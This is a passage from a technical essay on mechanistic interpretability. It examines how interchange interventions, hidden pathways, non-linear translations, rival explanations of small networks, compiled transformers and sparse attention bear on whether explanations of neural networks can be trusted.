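This doesn't fix the test in the three-unit network, because the direction for $h_1+h_2$ passes too. The output depends on only one combination of the three units, so removing the part of each direction that doesn't affect the output turns both into that combination. With the shortened directions, the sum keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$, so neither version of the test identifies the real route.

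Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in this network are artificial. As with the adder, a change of coordinates can swap the roles and make the suspicious direction the unit that carries $x$. They argue that GPT-2 is different because such a change would have to mix activations from separate components.

Wu and colleagues also doubted that there was anything to explain in GPT-2, because the swap in the MLP changed the model's preferred name in only about 4 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for a direction in the residual stream. They took this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and pointed out that the gap between two scores can shrink by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that small shifts still matter because several components often contribute to one signal, and three that each closed half the gap would together change the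 answer.

Part of the disagreement is about what a successful swap is supposed to show. If the goal is to influence GPT-2's choice of name, the direction works, though only weakly. But the claim that GPT-2 normally carries the order of the names through this MLP needs more support, and the result of swapping the whole MLP counts against it.

### Activations the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, distinguished harmless from harmful side effects of interventions. They call an intervention divergent if it produces activations outside the range that natural inputs produce. This happens easily: if natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, outside the disc. They also found divergence when they applied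 three common methods to trained models.

Divergence is harmless to most claims if the change does not affect later layers. It is pernicious, in their terms, if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects the output when an experimenter intervenes. The unit $h_2$ is one such pathway.

A common intervention adds the average difference between two classes to an activation, to turn one class into the other. Grant and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a small network with four inputs, $a$ to $d$, and three units:

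$$u_1=[0.75a+0.25b+0.5d-0.5]_+,\quad u_2=[b-0.5]_+,\quad u_3=[a+b-c-d]_+$$

The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative results become zero. The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. The average difference between its natural A and B activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations $(a,b,c,d)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
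| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions change the answer from B to A. One works through $u_1$, which natural A activations also use, and the other through $u_3$, which no natural activation uses. An experimenter who looks only at the answers would count both as successes.

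Grant and colleagues tried to prevent such cases by training interventions to stay close to natural activations with the same intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They warn that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit activates only when some combination of activations exceeds its highest value on the test prompts, so the models answered those prompts exactly as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the planted units off after an intervention and measure how much of the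 intervention's effect depended on them.

They then ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. In one task, the models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in another between "he" and "she". The table shows the percentage of successful swaps in which the planted pathways accounted for more than half of the score gap that produced the new answer.

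| Model | "is" or "are" | "he" or "she" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.2–7 | 90–95 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 17–26 | 81–91 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 46–47 | 86–97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47–76 | 95–100 |

The ranges cover three of the four kinds of planted pathway. In those three, at least one unit leaves its natural range. In the fourth, every existing neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination is unnatural. For this fourth kind, the share on the "is" or "are" task was 6.7 per cent on GPT-2 and 38.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B.

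These figures show what a learned intervention will do if a convenient hidden pathway exists, but not how often such pathways arise in training. Liu and Chen also chose how strongly the planted units affected the answer, and fewer swaps would presumably have used a weaker pathway.

Measuring the distance from natural activations at the point of intervention did not expose the false successes. Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it ranked a swap that succeeded through a planted pathway above a genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5. On the "he" or "she" task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small change alter the answer.

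Liu and Chen got better results by testing further along the network. They restricted each later MLP neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was at least 0.82 for the three kinds of pathway that leave the natural range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 for the fourth kind on the three larger models.

Training can also discourage the use of hidden pathways. On GPT-2's "he" or "she" task, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent. The success rate also fell, from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. But when the researchers prevented the search from using the model's real route, at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes relied on planted pathways despite the penalty.

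In the unaltered models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard methods depended on neuron activity outside its natural range. This is reassuring only about pathways that rely on such activity, because in the altered models the same check caught at most 2.6 per cent of false successes through the fourth kind of pathway. One warning sign came from Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 per cent of successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on out-of-range activity when the researchers excluded the most obvious directions from the search.

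### When a part does more than the whole

In the three-unit network, swapping only the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ raises the output by 4, and swapping only their difference lowers it by 4. The two effects cancel, so swapping both units completely has no effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes in any network, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

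Learned directions often have larger effects than the whole activation, and researchers have treated a larger effect as stronger evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models at the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Directions trained with the usual objective, cross-entropy, typically had 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the objective, training directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the typical result was within 3 per cent of that effect.

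Cross-entropy rewards making the desired answer more probable, and it doesn't stop when the effect matches what the network itself produces. In tasks where every pair of inputs contrasts the same two answers, geometry sets a limit on how far it can go. If $\theta$ is the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output reads, the largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole's effect, is approximately

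$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a maximum effect of about 3.3. The direction with this effect lies midway between the other two, so it combines a change that the inputs produce with a direction that affects the output, much like the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$.

Further inside six smaller models, swapping along learned directions had significantly larger effects than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B read a film review and had to choose between "great" and "terrible". Swapping the whole activation at the review's verb, in layer 10, produced 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the input, while swapping along the learned direction produced 86 per cent. The learned direction worked mainly by making later heads attend more to the verb. An intervention can therefore also distort the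 reason a head attends to a position, which query-key attribution tries to explain. Across all the sites, freezing attention removed 58 per cent of the learned directions' excess effect but only 10 per cent of the effect of whole swaps.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component can distinguish an exaggerated effect from one at a place the network may not use at all. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine closed 140.7 per cent of the gap between the two names, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole stream. Its effect was somewhat inflated, but the order of the names clearly travels through the stream at that point. There is no similar evidence for the direction in the MLP.

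However, the comparison shows only an activation's net effect, so it misses routes whose effects cancel out. Later layers can also offset a whole swap through self-repair, just as they offset a removal.

### Testing the tests

One way to test a measure is to try it on systems where everyone agrees on the right explanation. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures this way on ten simulated systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. For each system, they also made broken versions of the explanation or of the system itself, which a good measure should reject.

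Measures based on observation, matching outputs, or how much information the parts contain could not reliably distinguish valid explanations from broken ones. Only measures based on interventions could, and only if the interventions included the parts that the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues say that perfect interchange intervention accuracy isn't enough, because it checks only the output and the intermediate steps may still be wrong. Their new measure passed every test and needed as few as 30 sampled interventions to give a stable result.

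Méloux and colleagues specified by hand which parts of each system corresponded to which parts of the explanation. With a language model, researchers usually have to search for that correspondence, and the search itself can find hidden pathways. A bad match in a trained network could therefore still score well on a measure that works on the simulated systems.

Chance is another source of error. Researchers often try some interventions, look at the score and decide whether to continue, which makes it easy to stop at a lucky moment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives margins of error that allow for this. If a researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, a margin of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes 738 tests:

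$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times0.05^2}\approx 738$$

Asiaee's simplest method for researchers who check as they go gives a margin of about 11 points after 738 tests, instead of 5. In Asiaee's experiments, a more elaborate method that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simple one. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to correct for that choice.

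The guarantee applies only to the inputs and interventions the researcher has specified. For example, a score measured by swapping a tenth of an explanation's variables at a time may not hold when half of them are swapped. A narrow margin of error also does not show that the interventions worked through the network's normal pathway. If most swaps succeed through a hidden pathway, more tests will only measure that success rate more precisely.

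### What a profiler has to check against

Software profilers can also disturb what they measure. One that records every function call adds a little work to each call, so short functions may appear slower than they are.

But a programmer can check a profiler's results against the machine's specification. For the C program that adds up a table row by row, the programmer can calculate the number of cache fetches in advance. If the profiler reports eight times as many, the programmer can check whether the loop goes down the columns instead, whether the cache works as documented, or whether the profiler is counting something else.

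Researchers know a neural network's arithmetic just as exactly. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers know the causal model "with complete certainty", down to the individual parameters, and can read every value at once. But the parameters have no obvious meaning, and GPT-2 has no documentation of which part should carry the order of two names. When swapping one direction and swapping the whole MLP lead to different conclusions, researchers can settle the matter only by running more experiments.

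Being able to observe and change everything doesn't make up for the lack of such a document. Méloux and colleagues recall a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. The researchers could observe every part of the chip, and its engineers had designed it in orderly modules, but the methods failed to produce a meaningful account of how it was organised.

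## What changes when nobody designed the source level?

The engineers who designed that microprocessor could have checked Jonas and Kording's results against their own plans. Nobody has such plans for a trained network, which is the main objection to comparing explanations with code. A program has source code, a language definition and a compiler that is supposed to respect both, so a programmer who sees unexpected behavior can find out whether it breaks a guarantee. TCP's guarantee of reliable delivery fails when a cable is chewed through, but it still holds when an overloaded hub slows the connection. A C compiler that leaves a key in memory is following the language definition, even if the programmer wanted the key erased.

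Researchers train a neural network, study it, and then fit a description to what they find. If the description leaves out a route that data takes, the network hasn't violated a specification, because nobody designed it to match one. A critic can therefore say that nothing leaked and the explanation was false.

In the adder, both verdicts apply to the same claim. When half of x travels through $h_3$, the claim that $h_1$ carries x + y is incomplete because it leaves out $h_3$, and false because $h_1$ carries x/2 + y. But adding $h_3$ to the claim makes all its predictions correct, whereas no addition would correct the claim that the network multiplies x and y. So even without a contract, "leak" can still mean a fault that researchers can repair by adding what is missing.

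The lack of a contract causes more trouble when several explanations fit the same network but contradict one another. Even full abstraction, the strict standard for compilers, starts from source programs that somebody wrote. Without such a program, it isn't obvious which explanation to repair.

### What people did design

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." This is true of how a network performs its task, which no human designed. But people do write the tensor program, the code that specifies which tables of numbers the network multiplies and in what order, and this code fixes where information can move.

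The clearest example is the causal mask. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a position must not receive anything from later tokens, which would give away the answer. The designers therefore set the score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero:

$$A_{ij}=0\quad\text{whenever } j>i$$

In a text of 1,000 tokens, each head has a million pairs of positions. The mask blocks 499,500 of them, and training can't change that. We therefore know without an experiment that the second "Aunt" in the Aunt Sally prompt can't affect what Claude 3.5 Haiku stores at the first "Sally". The order of the layers also guarantees that layer 10 can't affect layer 5 at the same position within one pass.

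These guarantees cover only where data can move. The other 500,500 pairs stay open, and softmax gives each of them a weight above zero, so in exact arithmetic a head always draws at least a little on every earlier position. The tensor program doesn't specify what the moved data means. The designers also choose the training objective, but it rewards good predictions without specifying how the network should compute them. In concept bottleneck models, people also decide beforehand what each score should mean, though the scores often carry other information too.

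### 45,702 explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual criteria for a good explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check candidate explanations exhaustively.

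Researchers can begin with the network and look for a circuit, a subset of its neurons and connections that can perform the task without the rest. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Researchers then interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fits its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

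A simpler network shows how one circuit can have two readings. Suppose it has two hidden values, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $3a-2b$. A positive output counts as 1, and anything else counts as 0.

| Inputs that are 1 | $a$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One researcher reads $a$ as OR, because it is at least 1 when either input is 1, and $b$ as AND, because it exceeds 1 only when both inputs are 1. On this reading, the network computes "OR but not AND", which is XOR. Another researcher reads $a$ as AND, with a threshold between 1 and 2, and $b$ as OR. This second reading fits every row of the table equally well.

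An interchange intervention shows whether $b$ means OR or AND. In a run where only one input is 1, we replace $b$ with 3, its value from a run where both inputs are 1. If $b$ means OR, the network should still output 1, because OR is true in both runs. If $b$ means AND, it should output 0. The actual result is 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as 0, so $b$ means AND.

Interventions didn't settle which algorithm Méloux and colleagues' network used. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tried only two algorithms, and both had alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. There were 159 of these alignments in total, even after discarding any that were part of a larger one.

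Some of this disagreement may be harmless. If one layer computes a value and the next passes it on unchanged, a researcher can correctly locate the value in either layer, but Méloux and colleagues count the two locations as incompatible explanations. The disagreement is harder to dismiss when two different algorithms both pass every swap. Neither algorithm leaks by the definition used for the adder, because all their predictions succeed, yet each may leave out intermediate results that are central to the other.

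Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save time.

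Language models are far larger than these networks, but they also do far more, which may reduce the number of rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per network fell with each added gate up to four, with no clear change after that. They suspected that a network with more to do has less spare structure to support rival explanations. But a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues grant that the problem might disappear in language models, but they argue that anyone who believes this has to show why.

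### Making a rival explanation fit

Unread information makes it easier for a rival explanation to pass. The adder with an unread copy of x had $h_1=x+y$, $h_2=z$ and $h_3=x$, and it output $h_1+h_2$. The obvious explanation is that it adds x and y first, then z. A rival explanation is that it adds y and z first, then x.

No single value in the network holds y + z. But $h_1+h_2-h_3$ always equals y + z, so a researcher who can choose any coordinates can align the rival's intermediate sum with that combination. To swap the sum, the researcher keeps $h_2$ and $h_3$ fixed and adjusts $h_1$ until the combination has the right value.

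| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_1+h_2-h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Source input (4, 5, 7) | 9 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Base, with the combination from the source | 10 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 13 |

The rival explanation predicts 1 + (5 + 7) = 13, which matches the network's output. It predicts correctly for every pair of inputs because the output always equals the combination plus $h_3$. The obvious explanation also passes its own swap tests. Without the unread copy, the rival would fail because the first two digits (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce identical values in the network, so no formula could recover y from those values. Transformers probably contain many such copies because old results tend to stay in the residual stream.

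*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any reversible translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions.

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input exactly.
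- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition matters because, if the activations identify the input, a complicated enough translation can act like a lookup table. It recovers the input from the activations, computes what any chosen algorithm would have stored at that point, and presents this as though the network had stored it. After a swap, it selects activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Sutter and colleagues showed that, ignoring rounding, the second condition almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights. They acknowledge that the third can fail in some networks.

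A proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so the researchers trained translations of increasing complexity. They used a small network that correctly judged whether two pairs of objects show the same relation more than 99 per cent of the time. With a linear translation, which can only rotate or reflect the coordinates, the obvious algorithm fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With a non-linear translation, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the poor fit in the third layer was not good evidence of where the network does its work. With the most complex translation, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

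The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the open Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. The algorithm stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the right name. Only the two larger models learned the task. With a non-linear translation, the algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

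The theorem doesn't cover random models, because they fail its last condition. But the result for random models is more damaging to the method than the theorem is, because the skill must have come from the trained translation. An experimenter who saw only the score would think the model had implemented an algorithm that the experimenter had supplied.

### Three ways to reply

Philosophers had this argument long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, then saying that a system performs a computation means almost nothing. David Chalmers replied that the parts of a genuine computation must have the right causal relations to one another. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues'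 theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it holds even when the causal relations have to match.

The simplest remedy is to restrict which translations are allowed, usually to linear ones. This may suit neural networks, because later layers can easily read linearly stored information. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the fit with a linear translation also tracked the largest model's ability at the task, which it began to learn after about 3,000 training steps. The linear fit came close to perfect only once the model had finished training, whereas an eight-layer non-linear translation fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

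Sutter and colleagues find the restriction to linear translations intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. The restriction can also hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that stored each symbol in a sequence as a vector, whose direction gave the symbol and whose size gave its place in the sequence. A linear search would miss this, though Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. The restriction doesn't guarantee a single answer either, since the rival explanation of the adder used only addition and subtraction.

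Another remedy is to test the translation on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. The translation had apparently memorised facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which researchers located variables with linear translations and used those variables to predict how models would behave on altered tasks. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira, and a lookup table would be little help in predicting its answers.

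This reply is probably the most useful, because it gives experimenters something to measure. But it leaves the adder with two explanations, since the rival explanation's predictions hold for all digits.

Geiger and colleagues prefer a third reply. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that fits under some translation, but they say how well each one explains the network depends on the explanation's purpose. In their example, a circuit for the task about pairs of objects has one part that records whether the first pair matches and another that holds the final answer. No part records whether the second pair matches, but comparing the two parts reveals it, so a translation can make the circuit fit the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But to change the verdict on the first pair, an experimenter must set the part that records it to a fixed value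 and rewire the part holding the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

Suppose a child solves this task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair separately, we can expect them to manage shapes and arrows too once they learn to tell up arrows from down arrows. If the child's method is more like that circuit, we have less reason to expect this. The two descriptions agree on the original task, but anyone who wants to predict how the child will do on the new one has a reason to prefer the accurate description.

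The same reasoning helps with the adder. Suppose an engineer wants to save memory and sets the unread $h_3$ to zero in every run. The sums stay correct, and the explanation that starts with x + y still predicts every swap. The rival explanation now fails, because in the swap from the table the network would output 16 instead of 13. The engineer would therefore want the first explanation, while someone who only needs to control the output of the unmodified network could use either.

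Geiger and colleagues are less convincing when they play down how easily bad translations can be found. They write that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the necessary interventions even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true of one algorithm, which copies the first object and stayed at about 50 per cent. The learned translations worked very well for the other two algorithms on that task and for the one about names.

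Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reject the idea that an explanation's correctness depends on its purpose. They argue that a network contains exactly one explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its ur-explanation. It consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. On their account, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer. If they are right, the network takes the place of the missing source code, and an explanation can be false even if it serves every purpose. But someone still has to decide which translations are allowed when matching an explanation's values to activations, and Sutter and colleagues' result depends on that choice.

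### Is there a good higher level to find?

All three replies assume that large networks have a level of description worth finding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true. They accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of unreliable rules of thumb, and that networks often use concepts that aren't obvious to people.

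Others expect much less. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one guessed that large networks have hardly any abstractions, except extremely leaky ones, above the level of directions in the activations and simple functions of those directions. On this view, researchers may describe the low level accurately but will find it very hard to use those descriptions to understand the whole network.

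Another participant strongly disagreed, at least about very capable systems. People understand computer programs without thinking about transistors, and the same programs could run on transistors of a different design. Neural networks seem similar. Researchers can change the function that each neuron applies, or connect neurons at random, and as long as the network still trains well, it tends to learn roughly the same overall behaviour. This suggests that the behaviour has a description that doesn't depend on those details.

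The dispute was partly about what standard an explanation should meet. The sceptic meant a breakdown of the system that lets someone accurately predict everything it does, which the sceptic said people, animals, companies and markets also lack. The other participant was willing to give up accuracy for predictions about new situations, especially dangerous ones, and pointed out that people can often make such predictions about one another. By Spolsky's law, every useful abstraction fails the sceptic's standard to some degree. The sceptic could still be right about networks, because a description could fail too often to be worth relying on.

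Evidence that different networks share an algorithm would support the more hopeful view, and Sun and Toneva developed a way to look for such evidence without first identifying the algorithm. They make a variant of each of two models by altering parts that play no role in the task. If the models use different algorithms, each should be more similar to its own variant than to the other model. If they use the same algorithm, this should be true only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 0 when the comparison always gives the same result and 1 when both results are equally common.

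They applied it to the task about names in GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Earlier studies of circuits had also found that each family has its own consistent way of doing the task. So within a family, one description seems to hold across a large range of sizes, and a researcher could learn about the largest Pythia model by studying a small one. But two families trained on similar tasks learned different algorithms, so a researcher can't infer the description from the task alone.

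This is also a narrow task with a known solution, whereas the sceptical guess was about behaviour like predicting the next word of ordinary text. Sun and Toneva note that nobody knows how to write down an algorithm for that, and that a search for the relevant circuit might return the entire model.

### Networks that come with source code

A few transformers do have source code. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. One operation selects, for each position, the other positions that meet some condition. Another averages values over the selected positions, and the rest work on each position separately. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer without training.

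Suppose a program must decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. For each position, it can select and count all positions with the same number, then check whether any count exceeds one. In the compiled transformer, the condition "same number" becomes the query-key half of an attention head, and the check becomes part of an MLP. Each variable has its own directions in the residual stream. If a researcher's explanation of this transformer omits the count, anyone can find the omission by comparing the explanation with the program.

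Sun and Toneva used this task to test their congruity score. They wrote six solutions in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates. For each solution, they produced 100 transformers with different designs and weights, using Gupta and colleagues' method for keeping the algorithm the same. All 600 solved the task at least 96 per cent of the time, so they could not be distinguished by accuracy. Congruity was high between transformers with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected the similarity among the sorting programs.

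The source code shows which explanation is right, a reference that Méloux and colleagues lacked for their XOR network. Wrong explanations can still pass the tests, though. If someone compiled the program "add x and y, then add z" and left x in the residual stream, a rival explanation in which y and z are added first would still predict the result of every swap, but a reader of the program would know to reject it. Tracr translates a program one step at a time, so its source is also a reliable record of the steps. An optimising C compiler doesn't guarantee this.

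Somebody has to write the program for a compiled transformer, so compiled transformers are limited to tasks that people already know how to solve. This rules out most of what makes language models interesting. Compiled transformers are also much tidier than trained ones. A method that fails on a compiled transformer is probably no good, but success there is only weak evidence that it will work on GPT-2.

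### Training for fewer routes

One compromise is to let training find the algorithm but penalise complicated ones. Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2025 by forcing most of the weights in small transformers to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks became much easier to read. But sparser weights also made the models less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

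Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from finished models and reduced the connections between positions instead. They put a gate on each connection in an attention head. With $q_i$ and $k_j$ for the query and key, $v_j$ for the value and $A_{ij}$ for the usual attention weight, the head computes

$$\sum_j G_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad G_{ij}=1 \text{ with probability } \sigma(q_i^\top k_j), \text{ otherwise } 0$$

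where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Unlike softmax, a closed gate blocks the connection completely, and a head can close all its gates and fetch nothing.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases automatically until the error reaches that limit. An additional penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

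GPT-2 ended up with 0.22 per cent of its connections and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with 0.44 per cent. For GPT-2, that averages fewer than ten connections per head on the 64-token texts Draye and colleagues used. GPT-2's error rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50, equivalent to choosing among 33.1 equally likely tokens instead of 32.5. OLMo's rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and it kept most of its performance on standard tests.

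Explanations became much shorter for the sparse models. Draye and colleagues ranked the parts of each model by how much replacing them changed the answer, then looked for the smallest set that accounted for 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections. Because the researchers ranked the parts one at a time, self-repair could have hidden some that matter, and the remaining 10 per cent may depend on routes outside the set.

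Sparse attention also helps with feature graphs, where a single arrow across five layers of 12 heads could stand for 371,293 paths. If only one head per layer had an open gate between the relevant positions, information could go through that head or skip it, leaving $2^5=32$ paths, few enough for a researcher to inspect. The graph still has to show why a gate opened, because queries and keys control the gates just as they control attention weights. A gate that opens in one context and closes in another can affect the answer even when it is closed and carries no information.

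It is less clear what the sparse model reveals about the original. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant, but they also report that keeping only the strongest connections in a finished model, without further training, ruins its performance. The original evidently relied on many of the weaker connections, and the additional training let the model work without them, perhaps by doing the same computation in a different way.

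Their small demonstration model supports the same conclusion. When trained normally to add two-digit numbers, it spread information about each digit over all the positions, but when trained with the penalty, it computed the sum through a few connections that a person can follow. Both versions got the sums right, so an explanation of the sparse version would predict the normal version's answers while leaving out most of the routes that information takes through the normal version.
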